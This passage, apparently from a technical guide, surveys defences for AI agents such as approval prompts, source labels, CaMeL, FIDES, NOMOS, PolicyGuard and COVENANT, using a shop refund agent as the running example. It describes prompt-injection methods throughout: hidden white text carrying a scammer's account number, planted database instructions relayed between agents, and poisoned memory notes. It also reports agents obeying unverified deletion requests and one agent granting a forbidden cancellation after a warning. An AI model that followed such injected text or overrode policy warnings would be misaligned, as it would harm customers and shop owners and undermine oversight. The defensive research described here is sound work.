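The timing of a consent request also matters. A consent screen at the start of a task appears before anyone knows which calls the agent will make, and a request after an irreversible step comes too late to prevent it. Surapani and colleagues propose letting low-risk reads proceed with logging, leaving medium-risk calls to checks at the server, and asking a person about actions such as payments, deletions and external messages. In the salary example, a fixed rule refuses the email before the user is asked, so nothing leaks if the user ignores the request.

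People who see too many permission requests learn to approve them automatically. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of Claude's plans. Most prompts concern safe commands, so the 97% figure alone is weak evidence of automatic approval. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, and their catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

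The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Adding the testers' judgment would have helped very little, since they caught only six commands that the automated check allowed. Anthropic was making the case for its own product. The testers also had no code of their own at risk, so careful developers may do better. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

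Evidence from ordinary work supports this. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their line-by-line comments fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code fell in the same projects over the same period, though some reviewers may have learned which agents to trust.

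*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt didn't show what the command would do. For instance, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain anything.

Prompting people less often doesn't necessarily make them more careful. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. People who had to approve every action allowed 40% of the out-of-task actions. Another group first set standing rules of "allow," "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still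 had to decide most cases later. They received fewer prompts, about 11 on average, yet approved 67% of the out-of-task actions they were asked about.

Nearly everyone approved one of the seven actions, a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Without that action, the approval rates are 32% and 61%. The comparison is imperfect because the second group's rules determined which prompts they received, but fatigue alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Some people may have liked the extra help.

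*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource. In its model, sending more actions to a tiring reviewer can eventually make the system less safe. The result doesn't come from a study of people, so it can't show how many requests a clerk at the shop can handle. The shop could measure that by planting known errors to test whether reviewers still catch them, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests. For example, a manager might occasionally add a test refund with mismatched order numbers, after making sure that approving it cannot move any money.

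### Who writes the rules, and what enforces them

Standing rules also differ in what enforces them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 59 papers, 21 production agent systems and 26 security plugins, as of April 2026. Of the 21 systems, 15 asked people to approve actions while the agent ran, 16 let them limit its reach, and 14 let them write policies.

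Wang and colleagues found that 5 of 14 production policy layers rely on the model's compliance. Like the shop's written $200 limit, these rules are only text in the model's instructions, as in Claude Code's CLAUDE.md file and Cursor's rules files. The count is approximate because two of the paper's four named examples are missing from its table of the 14 layers. None of the 13 academic policy designs rely on the agent's compliance, and most use a separate program to apply fixed rules.

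How firmly a system enforces a rule tends to depend on who wrote it. End users write ordinary sentences, which often become instructions to the model. Developers and administrators write configuration files or code, which a separate program can enforce. A shop manager can add "never email customer data to outsiders" to the agent's instructions in a minute, but may need a programmer to make the email tool block such emails.

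Wang and colleagues also found that none of the 21 systems automatically compared an agent's actions with the user's request, but Claude Code's auto mode now does. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by November auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. Users can also add plain-language blocking rules to the prompt of auto mode's classifier, so a check outside the agent can use them, although a model still has to interpret them.

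## Tracking where data came from inside the agent program

In the salary example, a check could refuse the email only because the system had marked the calendar invitation as untrusted. A tool call doesn't include where its data came from, but every document the agent reads passes through the harness, so the harness can record the source of each piece of data and pass that record to the check with the call.

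A *source label* marks a piece of data with where it came from and who may receive it. The general technique, *information-flow control*, dates from the 1970s.

### How labels combine

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use two kinds of label. An integrity label is either "trusted" or "untrusted". A confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data. When a program makes new data *z* out of *x* and *y*, the label of *z* is the *join* of the other two:

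ℓ<sub>z</sub> = ℓ<sub>x</sub> ⊔ ℓ<sub>y</sub>

For integrity, the join of trusted and untrusted is untrusted. For confidentiality, only people who may read both *x* and *y* may read *z*.

This handles the case of the courier who was allowed to have the customer's address but not her order history. Shop staff may read both, so only they may read a message that contains both, and a check can stop it from going to the courier.

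Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, apply two rules when labelled data reach a tool:

- **Trusted action:** the call goes ahead only if the decision to make it, and every argument that needs to be trusted, came from trusted data.
- **Permitted flow:** data go out only if every recipient may read them.

A tool that only looks something up doesn't have to satisfy either rule. A tool that moves money must satisfy the trusted-action rule, and a tool that sends data out must satisfy at least one of the two. A clerk can therefore deliberately send an order history to a new accountant, and an agent that has read a stranger's email can still send people data they were already allowed to read.

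These rules block a lot of useful work when applied to an ordinary agent. It is hard to tell which parts of its input a language model used, so the harness gives everything the model writes the combined label of everything in its context. After the agent reads one customer's email, all its later calls count as untrusted, including the refund. Costa and colleagues measured this in 2025 on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, banking, travel and Slack tasks with planted attacks. An agent running GPT-4o completed 98.8% of the banking tasks without the rules and 37.5% with them.

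### CaMeL and a false account number

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) introduced Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which keeps untrusted text away from the model that makes the plan. CaMeL builds on a two-model design from 2023 by the software developer Simon Willison. Willison's *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) walks through a program like those CaMeL produces.

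Suppose a customer paid for a $40 kettle by bank transfer, so the shop has no card to refund. She emails to say that it arrived broken and gives her account number. Below her message she has forwarded a delivery notice, which she doesn't know is from a scammer. It includes a line of white text with a different account number for refunds. A clerk tells the agent to refund $40 to the account in the latest email, and CaMeL turns this into a short program:

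```
email = get_latest_email()
account = ask_quarantined_model("Find the customer's account number", email)
send_refund(amount=40, account=account)
```

It then goes as follows:

1. A *privileged model* writes the program from the clerk's request and the descriptions of the tools. It never reads the email.
2. An interpreter runs the first line and stores the email with a label naming its source, an outside sender.
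3. The interpreter passes the email to a *quarantined model*, which has no tools. The white text fools this model, and it returns the scammer's account number.
4. The interpreter gives the number the same label as the email, because the number came from the email.
5. Before sending the refund, the interpreter runs the shop's policy for that tool. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later design based on CaMeL, describes these policies as Python functions that receive the call, its arguments and their labels, and return "allow" or "deny". The shop's policy requires an account number from a trusted source, so it returns "deny".

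The scammer's text fooled a model, but it could change only the value of one variable. It could not add a line that emails the customer list to a stranger. That variable held the account number, though, so without the policy in step 5, the interpreter would have paid the scammer. The CaMeL paper identifies this flaw in Willison's two-model design and adds labels and policies to fix it.

The same policy would also block the customer's real account number, because it came from the same email. The harness could ask the clerk to approve the payment, but a better solution is to get the number from the shop's bank records, which show which account paid for the order and which the shop can mark as trusted. If the clerk asks for a refund to the account that paid, the privileged model can write a program that looks up the number in those records instead of taking it from the email.

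*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) offers a less strict alternative. It lets a user name one document as the source for one argument, as in "pay $100 to the recipient named in this bill", and then refuses an identical payment if the account number came from anywhere else. This would stop a false number that arrived in a separate message, but probably not one hidden in the email the clerk had named. On AgentDojo with the model Qwen3-max, ToolFence reduced successful attacks from 21.2% to 0% and lowered task success by 2.0 percentage points. On the subset of tasks that Li and colleagues timed, it took 1.63 times as long as an undefended agent, while CaMeL took 12.95 times as long.

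### Letting the planner open some of the text

CaMeL's privileged model has to finish its program before anything opens the email. The program can include branches, but the model must think of them in advance. FIDES, the design from Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, lets the planning model choose one step at a time. When a tool returns untrusted text, the harness stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner then has three options:

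- It can pass the variable to another tool without reading it.
- It can have a quarantined model process the text, and can restrict the answer to a fixed format such as yes or no.
- It can open the variable and read everything, after which its context counts as untrusted and the rules block many later actions.

The restricted answer is useful for a question like "Does this email report a broken item?" A yes or no can't contain an attacker's instructions, so the shop might act on it. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their AgentDojo tests because most of the tasks didn't need it, so their results don't show how well it works.

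Those 2025 results are now mainly of historical interest. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its rules off, and none against FIDES with its rules on. With the rules on, FIDES completed 52.5% of the banking tasks. Many of the tasks it failed required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules are meant to prevent.

Kolluri and colleagues, also mostly at Microsoft, have since tested FIDES with GPT-5. They built Prudentia, a version that gives the planner the labels and rules so that it can look for a plan that complies. All the agents in their comparison could ask a person to approve a call that the rules would block, but the ordinary agent had to ask before every consequential call.

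| Agent (GPT-5, AgentDojo) | Tasks completed without asking anyone | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Requests to a person, over all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Ordinary agent with labels | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

On these figures, labels can greatly reduce interruptions without reducing how much work an agent completes. The comparison assumes that a person would stop every attack that reached them. This makes the ordinary agent look better than it should, because Anthropic's testers approved many dangerous commands. However, with GPT-4o, the only model with cost estimates, Prudentia cost roughly four to ten times as much per task as the ordinary agent with labels, though Kolluri and colleagues had not yet tried to make it cheaper.

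### Using a model only to extract facts

CaMeL and FIDES both change how the agent plans. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) leaves the agent free to plan and checks each call just before it runs. The check applies fixed rules to a short record of facts about the call. Ordinary code fills in the facts it can read directly, such as whether the tool sends data out. A language model fills in those that require interpreting text, such as where an argument came from, by choosing from a fixed list of answers. Code then combines the facts using "and", "or" and "not".

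For the refund, the record might show that the tool moves money, that the account number came from an email, and that no clerk has approved the payment. A rule then refuses the call based on these facts. The model supplied one of them but was not involved in the decision.

The rules come in three layers. The first limits each task to the tools and resources it needs, the second contains prohibitions that apply to every task, and the third sets conditions such as getting approval first. A language model drafts the rules before deployment. The Z3 solver then searches for any combination of facts in which the rules would violate a stated safety requirement, and an administrator reviews the result.

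Z3 can prove that the rules satisfy those requirements, but not that the facts they rely on are correct. If the scammer's email gets the model to answer that the account number came from the clerk, the rules may allow the payment. CaMeL's interpreter determines where the number came from by tracking data through the program, so no wording in the email can change the result.

Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with 60 longer tasks. In AgentDyn, the agent often has to act on information from outside documents while ignoring malicious instructions in the same place. These are the results with the model DeepSeek-v4-pro, including Progent, a system that applies rules to tool names and arguments:

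| Defence | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn tasks completed | AgentDyn attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8% | 6.1% | 76.7% | 8.6% |
| ActGov | 75.5% | 0% | 60.0% | 0.7% |
| Progent | 81.6% | 0.8% | 21.7% | 1.4% |
| CaMeL, as adapted for the test | 20.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The task columns cover runs without an attack. On AgentDyn, ActGov prevented attacks in about 8% of cases but lost about 17% of ordinary tasks. That tradeoff is worthwhile if a successful attack would empty a bank account, but not if it would only send a harmless message.

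ActGov also had an advantage because its rules came from the other half of the same benchmark's attack cases. When Zhang and colleagues applied rules developed on AgentDojo to AgentDyn, no attack succeeded, but task completion fell to 10.0%. A shop would have to develop the rules on its own tasks and probably revise them whenever it added a tool.

### How much CaMeL's results depend on the set-up

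CaMeL may still be useful in practice despite its zero on AgentDyn. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark in which one agent hands out professional tasks to four others. There, CaMeL lowered task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

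One reason may be that the benchmark's tool descriptions left out the format of each tool's reply. The privileged model needs that format because it has to write the code that handles a reply before any reply exists. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add the formats to get reasonable results. AgentDyn's tasks are also a bad fit for a program written in advance, because the right next step often depends on a document the agent hasn't opened yet.

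Security results don't carry over automatically either. *INFUSE* (2026), a prompt injection benchmark, tested a CaMeL-style check on shell commands, and attack success stayed about the same. The paper limits this finding to its own adaptation, which didn't include all of CaMeL.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also measured how often attacks succeeded on a version of AgentDojo that divides the work among several agents. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, compared with 0.2% with CaMeL in every agent. Two older models, GPT-4.1 (36.1%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (24.6%), accounted for most of the 12.9% average. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but these attacks were fixed, and attackers who adapt to their target have had some success against every leading model.

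The low figures come from running CaMeL without any policies, so they reflect only the effect of the fixed program, which would not have stopped the payment to the scammer.

### Labels that the model cannot be trusted to apply

All these designs require the harness to track where each piece of text came from. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) tested the alternative of letting the model judge which instructions have authority, using agents that could delete files. In one test, the agent's memory contained a colleague's casual request to delete a folder, which gave a reason but claimed no authority. Each of the ten models tested obeyed in at least 71 of 150 trials. The models broke no rule, because their instructions didn't prohibit deletion, but they acted readily on text that nobody had verified.

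Leong published the study in August 2026 and corrected it in October, withdrawing or narrowing several of its main claims. The figures here come from the corrected version.

Leong then moved the decision outside the model. Across three models, attacks succeeded in 18.5% of trials with no defence and in none under the strictest setting. Under that setting, the harness checks the source label on each request for a privileged action and, if the source is the wrong kind, refuses the request without calling the model. The setting also blocked every harmless privileged request that came from a user or a tool. Such a rule would protect a refund agent from scammers' emails, but the agent would also never act on a customer's request for a refund.

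Another experiment used cryptographic signatures, which let the harness confirm who wrote a record before the model reads it. The harness rejected all 750 records that were forged, altered, reused or unsigned. A separate check limited deletions to one folder and blocked all 83 attempts to delete anything outside it. These checks follow fixed rules, so the results show that the code worked but don't measure how well it would withstand a determined attacker.

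The signatures did not help when a legitimate program had signed a record containing an attacker's text. When the attacker used that text to request a deletion inside the permitted folder, the deletion went ahead in 31 of 42 trials. A valid signature identifies the signer, who may have no authority over the requested action. In the shop, a program that signs every incoming email would also put a valid signature on the scammer's email.

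### How labels get lost

A label is useful only while it stays attached to the data. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three agents, each running CaMeL. One coordinated the work, one read a database and one sent notifications. A user asked the agents to summarize job applicants' details and send the summary to Julie on Slack, but the database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address.

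The coordinator and the database agent wrote the same programs they would have written without the attack. But the coordinator included the summary, which still contained the planted instruction, in its message to the notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so its privileged model read the instruction and added a line that emailed the data to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering*, and it accounted for every attack that succeeded when each agent ran CaMeL separately.

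The solution is to split each message between agents into an instruction and a set of variables. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains data from a tool, so that data can be passed only in variables. The variables keep their labels, and the receiving agent's privileged model can't read them. With this change, none of the attacks succeeded, but task completion on AssetOpsBench fell by a further 3.2 percentage points on average.

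An agent's memory can lose labels in the same way. Suppose the refund agent saves a summary of the customer's email as a plain note, including the scammer's account number. In a later session, the agent may treat that note as the shop's own record. To prevent this, the harness has to give the summary the labels of everything that went into it and store them with the note. As a further precaution, ToolFence issues new permissions for each task, so an approval from an earlier task can't authorise a payment in the current one.

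Labels can also miss cases where untrusted data determines whether an action happens. For example, a program might send $40 to the account in the bank records if an email reports a broken kettle, and otherwise do nothing. The amount and the account are both trusted, but whoever wrote the email decided whether the money was sent. Confidential data can leak in a similar way when an outsider can infer something from which tools the agent calls. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would stop an agent from doing almost anything outsiders can observe once it has read private data. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* uses a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that Python's error handling makes strong guarantees harder, since an error can also change which lines run.

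### Deciding when untrusted data are good enough

If untrusted data could never lead to an action, the shop could not act on anything its customers wrote. So at some point a person or a policy has to accept such data, a step called *endorsement*.

Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email containing a to-do list with ten items, each of which requires a consequential action. In Prudentia, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate calls. But one careless endorsement allows all ten actions, including any that an attacker added to the list. Prudentia has no similar shortcut for releasing confidential data, because whether that is appropriate usually depends on who is receiving the data and why.

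Someone also has to assign the labels. In their AgentDojo tests, Costa and colleagues marked a type of field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A shop has no such list of attacks, so it has to judge each field separately. For example, a mail server can often authenticate the sender's address, but the sender can write anything in the subject line. According to Willison, CaMeL's designers acknowledge that users have to write and maintain the policies. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, is nervous about any design that requires ordinary users to think about security policies.

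### Trusted data can be wrong

CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, which is reasonable when the user is a clerk. If customers wrote to the agent directly and the harness treated their messages as the request, CaMeL would also treat a false account number in a message as trusted. To prevent this, the shop would have to label customers' messages as untrusted and supply the trusted instructions itself.

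Kolluri and colleagues point out that labels can replace human approval as a defence against attacks, but not against a model that misunderstands its task. Labels also don't catch a genuine clerk's mistakes. If the clerk types 4471 instead of 4417, the program sends $40 to a stranger even though every label is correct.

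## Turning an organisation's written rules into checks on tools

Source labels can keep a scammer's account number out of a refund, but they don't include the deadline for returning a kettle. That deadline is in the shop's written policy, and someone has to turn the policy into conditions that software can test before a tool runs.

### A refund policy as a condition

Suppose the shop starts selling ovens, so its flat $200 limit no longer works. The new policy reads "refund within 30 days, never above the order value, with a manager's approval over 500 dollars". As a condition on a refund call, it might look like this:

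```
allow refund(order, amount) if
    today - delivery_date(order) <= 30 days
    and amount + earlier_refunds(order) <= amount_charged(order)
    and (amount <= 500 or manager_approved(order, amount))
```

Writing the condition forces the shop to make choices that the sentence left open. The 30 days could start at purchase or at delivery, and could end when the customer asks for a refund or when the shop pays it. This version counts from delivery to payment, so a customer who asked in time could lose her refund because a clerk took a week to reply. It also applies the $500 threshold to each call separately, so an agent could send two $300 refunds on an $800 oven without approval.

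The facts come from several places:

| Fact | Where the check can get it |
|---|---|
| Order number and amount | The tool call, which a gateway can read |
| Today's date | The clock of the machine that runs the check |
| Delivery date | The shop's order records |
| Amount charged and earlier refunds | The payment service |
| Manager's approval | A system that the manager logs into and the agent cannot write to |

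A gateway that receives only the tool call could check whether the amount exceeds $500, but it could not check the rest of the condition. The shop's refund service is a better place to check the whole condition because it can look up the other facts. The payment service can then enforce the order-value limit again. The approval has to name the order and the amount, or the agent could use it for a different refund.

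Now suppose the policy also says "only if the customer acted in good faith". No record shows the customer's intentions. The shop could substitute a limit of three refunds a year, but that would refuse an honest customer with bad luck and pay a first-time fraudster. A model could read her messages and give an opinion, but that opinion might change from one run to the next. Software can reliably check whether a clerk with the right authority has recorded a decision about good faith, but the clerk still has to make that decision.

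### NOMOS: compile, check, replay, enforce

A company with hundreds of written rules may want to automate their translation into tool checks. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a compiler that turns a policy document into rules stored as data. Each rule contains a named condition, the tools it guards and the policy sentence it came from. A "forbidden" rule blocks a call while its condition holds, and a "precondition" blocks a call until its condition holds. If a fact needed to evaluate the condition is missing, a forbidden rule lets the call through and a precondition blocks it, so the compiler defaults to preconditions for confirmations and authorisations.

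The process has six steps:

1. Ordinary code splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model matches each clause to tools and to a condition from a fixed list. A person has already written the list and the code that evaluates each condition. The model makes five attempts, and candidates that appear in too few of them drop out.
3. Code compares the candidates with the tools' *schemas*, the published descriptions of each tool's arguments. It repairs or rejects rules that could never work.
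4. Code writes out the surviving rules.
5. The rules run over transcripts of an unprotected agent, to find any that would have refused legitimate calls.
6. In live use, a gate applies the rules to each call without a model. It takes facts from tool results and the user's messages, and ignores the agent's own claims.

The third step caught serious mistakes. One retail policy requires agents to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two lookup tools that perform it, so no tool could ever have run. Other candidate rules required the customer's confirmation before a harmless lookup. The checks found structural defects in 29 of 79 candidates for an airline and 7 of 53 for a retailer. After the compiler merged duplicates, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained. In a separate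 test with these checks switched off, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not function. A larger commercial model made some of the same errors.

A rule can fit the schemas and still reverse the policy it came from. A telecom policy said to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request, but the compiler banned payment requests while a bill is overdue. In the replay, this rule blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful conversations. The same condition also applied to the tool for restoring a phone line, where it blocked none of 44 calls. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend repairing the link between a rule and one tool rather than deleting the rule.

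They tested the gate on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, with a small open model as the agent. They measured violations against a separate set of rules that they wrote by hand. The share of the agent's changes to records that broke one of these rules fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer. If the policy is read as letting one "yes" confirm several announced changes, the drops are smaller, from 36.8% to 2.6% for the airline and from 13.6% to 5.3% for the retailer. The airline agent also completed more tasks, while the retail agent's success rate hardly changed.

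The gate also made mistakes. The compiler turned "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" into a rule that blocked every use of the tool for changing flights, even though customers also need that tool to upgrade their cabin, which the policy allows. A second model's review of individual refusals revealed the error. Comparing the compiled rules with the hand-written ones could not reveal it, because both contained it.

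Missing rules are harder to notice because nothing gets refused. Of the 40 retail violations that passed the gate, 21 fell under two clauses that the compiler had never turned into rules. One of those clauses limits which card or account may receive a refund.

### Progent: a new policy for each task

NOMOS compiles a company's policy once, whereas *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) derives a policy from each request. A language model writes the policy as rules over tool names and arguments, such as "allow a Slack message only to alice", and proposes changes as the agent learns more about the task. Ordinary code checks each tool call and blocks any that no rule allows.

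For example, a user asks the agent to do whatever is on the to-do list in Alice's email. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The task on the list is to post a summary of recent emails on Slack, so the model proposes to allow the tools needed for that. One of the recent emails might contain an attacker's request to forward the whole inbox, and the model might propose to allow that too.

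With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, Progent cut successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the simulated user approved every proposed expansion of the agent's permissions. When Yu and colleagues ran Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks with their own small model, successful attacks fell from 46.5% to 5.6%, compared with 0% for NOMOS. Twelve of the 16 attacks that succeeded against Progent involved two requests to pay a bill. Neither request named the recipient's account, so a policy derived from either one could not specify the recipient.

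NOMOS did better because its rules came from a written banking policy that allowed payments only to accounts that the user had named or that appeared in the transaction history. Yu and colleagues had to write that policy themselves, since the benchmark has none. The rule also blocked payment of one of the two legitimate bills, because the account number appeared only in the bill. In 8 of 288 attack runs, the agent sent an injected payment to someone already in the transaction history, which the rule permits.

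This kind of rule works poorly for tasks that depend on what the agent reads. In AgentDojo's Slack tasks, users often want the agent to open a link or message a channel that it finds while working. Similar rules stopped every attack there but reduced ordinary task success from 90.5% to 14.3%.

### PolicyGuard: a model that reads the conversation

Many business rules depend on what people have said. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) found that 29 of the 43 requirements it examined in τ²-bench's airline policy depended on the conversation or on earlier tool results. For example, an agent might have to offer insurance before booking, but the booking call looks the same whether or not it did.

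They prove that a guard with access only to the call must make some errors in such cases. Let *A* be the call, *H* the history before it, and *p* the probability that the call complies given both. If the guard scores each call between 0 and 1, its average squared error is at least

E[*p*(1 − *p*)] + E[Var(*p* | *A*)].

The first term is the error that would remain even with the full history, and the second is the error added by not having it. Suppose half of all identical booking calls follow a customer's confirmation and half don't. With the history, *p* is always 1 or 0 and the first term is zero. Without it, the best possible score is 0.5 every time, which gives an error of 0.25, no better than guessing.

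PolicyGuard therefore gives a second model the conversation, the policy text and a checklist for the tool. The reviewer checks each call that would change a record, then either approves it or returns feedback on what is missing. With GPT-5.4 as both agent and reviewer, the share of airline tasks completed in all four attempts rose from 46% to 58%. Having the agent review its own calls with the same checklist raised it only to 50%. When Kang and colleagues tested a reviewer that had neither the checklist nor the conversation, the agent failed all 104 runs that required a change.

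They also tested ToolGuard, which compiles the policy into code that doesn't read the conversation. It helped GPT-5.4, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 72% to 58% because the code blocked too many legitimate changes.

The theorem supports giving checks the history, which fixed code can also use. NOMOS's gate, for instance, records whether the user has confirmed. A model handles unexpected wording better but takes longer. When Yu and colleagues reimplemented a PolicyGuard-style reviewer, simulations took 37.1 seconds, 74% longer than the 21.3 seconds with their gate. The reviewer made 347 model calls over 250 conversations, and the difference in task success between the reviewer and the gate was not statistically significant. With a small local model as reviewer, results were significantly worse than with the gate.

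A model reviewer can also get simple facts wrong. Yu and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to audit their hand-written rules, and the model and the rules disagreed on 77 calls. Transcripts showed that the model was wrong in 30 of these cases, including some in which it decided that a booking made 23 hours earlier was outside a 24-hour cancellation window. The rules were wrong in three, and nearly all the rest were disagreements about how to interpret the policy. This is a reason for the shop to check dates and amounts with code, and to use a model for questions such as whether the customer accepted a replacement instead of a refund.

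A designer also has to decide what happens when the reviewer breaks down. *TACT-Bench* (2026), which compares defences against manipulative customers, runs PolicyGuard in a fail-open setting, so calls go ahead if the review can't be completed. That setting would be a poor choice for a $600 refund, because the money could go out unreviewed.

### COVENANT: enforcing a whole procedure

Some policies prescribe a sequence of steps, with branches. *COVENANT* (Wang, Zheng and Wei, 2026) compiles such instructions into a tree of steps and choices, then into a graph. A controller tracks the agent's place in the graph and gives it one step at a time. The controller moves on only after the result passes the checks for that step, and otherwise has the agent try again.

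The COVENANT evaluation covered 120 tasks with five agent programs and five models, each run with and without COVENANT, for 3,000 pairs of runs. COVENANT raised the success rate from 43.2% to 73.1%. In 1,081 pairs, only the run with COVENANT succeeded, and in 184, only the run without it did. The average time per task rose from 145 to 360 seconds. The tested versions included code written for particular benchmarks, such as corrections to arguments, so the controller may not account for all of the improvement.

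Airline tasks were the only group that got worse. One task, which asked the agent to cancel every reservation that met certain conditions, accounted for 24 of the 184 broken runs. The compiled procedure didn't explicitly include repeating a step for several reservations, so the agent often cancelled one and stopped.

Wang and colleagues prove that converting the tree into the graph neither adds nor removes a path, so if the tree contains only permitted paths, the graph does too. But the compiler builds the tree from prose that a language model interprets, and no theorem covers that interpretation. The proof is also consistent with the airline failure, because a tree that omits a permitted path can still contain only permitted paths.

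Another theorem guarantees that the controller records a result only after the result passes every enabled check. This protects the controller's records but not the outside world. If a check runs after the refund tool, the money may already be gone when the controller rejects the step. The guarantee also does not cover actions that bypass the controller or mistakes by a model that performs the checks.

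### How strongly task state should bind an agent

COVENANT's controller needs a record of which steps are finished. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, tested how firmly software should hold an agent to such a record. A simulated user gave the agent a purchasing plan and then sent 44 messages. The user asked for steps out of order, cancelled one midway and sometimes mentioned a finished step without asking for it to be redone. A run succeeded only if the agent carried out each required step exactly as many times as the user had ordered, and did nothing else.

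The agent received the state of the plan in one of four ways. It had only the conversation, or an accurate checklist as well, or an instruction each turn such as "already done", or that instruction plus a gate that refused steps the plan didn't allow. These are the success rates for plans with ten steps:

| State given to the agent | Qwen3.6-35B | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
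| Conversation only | 25% | 38% | 80% |
| Checklist | 32% | 55% | 80% |
| Instruction each turn | 68% | 84% | 88% |
| Instruction and gate | 98% | 98% | 95% |

Without reasoning, the models often repeated a finished step even when the checklist marked it as done. Reasoning narrowed the gaps so much that no single difference between adjacent rows in the last column is statistically significant.

Enforcement also helped on τ²-bench's airline tasks, where a gate compiled from the policy raised Qwen3-235B's success rate from 39% to 54%. Showing the agent the relevant state without a gate achieved 52%, so most of the gain may not need a gate. However, this approach let four forbidden changes through, compared with none under the gate. The gate made no clear difference for Qwen3.6-35B. Only 3.5% of that model's runs contained a violation the gate could catch, because its typical mistake was a wrong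 flight or payment detail in a permitted change.

On a third benchmark, PM-Bench, the enforcement gate lowered the agent's score. The agent had to notice from short stories when errands were due, and the gate relied on a model's judgment of the same stories. With Qwen3.6-35B, the gate refused about 22 choices per run, 17 of them correct. The agent scored 0.63 with no help, 0.55 with this gate and 0.72 with a simple checklist. It scored 0.66 with a different gate that used only the record of finished and cancelled errands.

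Even a sound rule blocks correct actions if the record it checks is wrong or out of date. Zhang and colleagues deliberately corrupted the purchasing record. With an average of 0.8 errors per run, success under the gate fell from 98% to 72%, and with 1.9 errors it fell to 41%. In the shop, a refund might fail at the bank after the shop's system has marked it as paid. A gate that relies on that mark would refuse the customer's real refund as a duplicate. The purchasing system reduced this risk by marking a step as done only when it had a receipt.

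The agent also has to find out about a refusal in time. In one set of runs, the gate notified the agent only on the next turn, and 70 of 86 refused steps looked to the user like completed work. When the gate notified the agent in the same turn, none of 89 refused steps did.

### Who checks the translation

All of these systems depend on a correct translation from prose. Kang and colleagues point out that a formal check of compiled rules doesn't establish that the rules capture the original policy. A solver can find two rules that contradict each other, but it can't determine that the shop meant 30 days from delivery. Yu and colleagues describe how some compilers have a model write test cases and then revise the code until it passes, but a model that misread the policy may write tests with the same mistake.

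Translating the same policy twice can also produce different checks. One set of airline rules from Zhang and colleagues blocked none of the 49 changes in the benchmark's reference solutions. A fresh compilation of the same policy, with a slightly earlier list of conditions, blocked 10 of them. Zhang and colleagues suggest testing compiled rules on hand-written cases and replaying known correct solutions. A rule that fails could become a warning that the agent may override.

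Warnings do not reliably stop an agent from breaking a rule. In the airline test, the agent received 30 warnings and went ahead with a forbidden change after 8 of them. In one case, the simulated customer said that a colleague had already promised a cancellation, and the agent granted it "as a goodwill gesture".

At the shop, the person who wrote the refund policy should supply the expected answers before seeing the compiled rule. A few cases near the boundaries would expose most of the ambiguities:

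| Case | Expected answer |
|---|---|
| $500 refund on day 30, no approval | Allow |
| $501 refund on day 30, no approval | Refuse |
| $40 refund on day 31 | Refuse |
| $300 refund after an earlier $300 on an $800 oven, no approval | The manager must decide what the policy means |
| $40 refund, delivery date missing | Send to a clerk |

The shop should rerun these tests whenever the policy, the model that compiles it or a tool changes. If the shop extends returns to 60 days over Christmas and nobody updates the rule, the gate will block valid refunds until someone complains.

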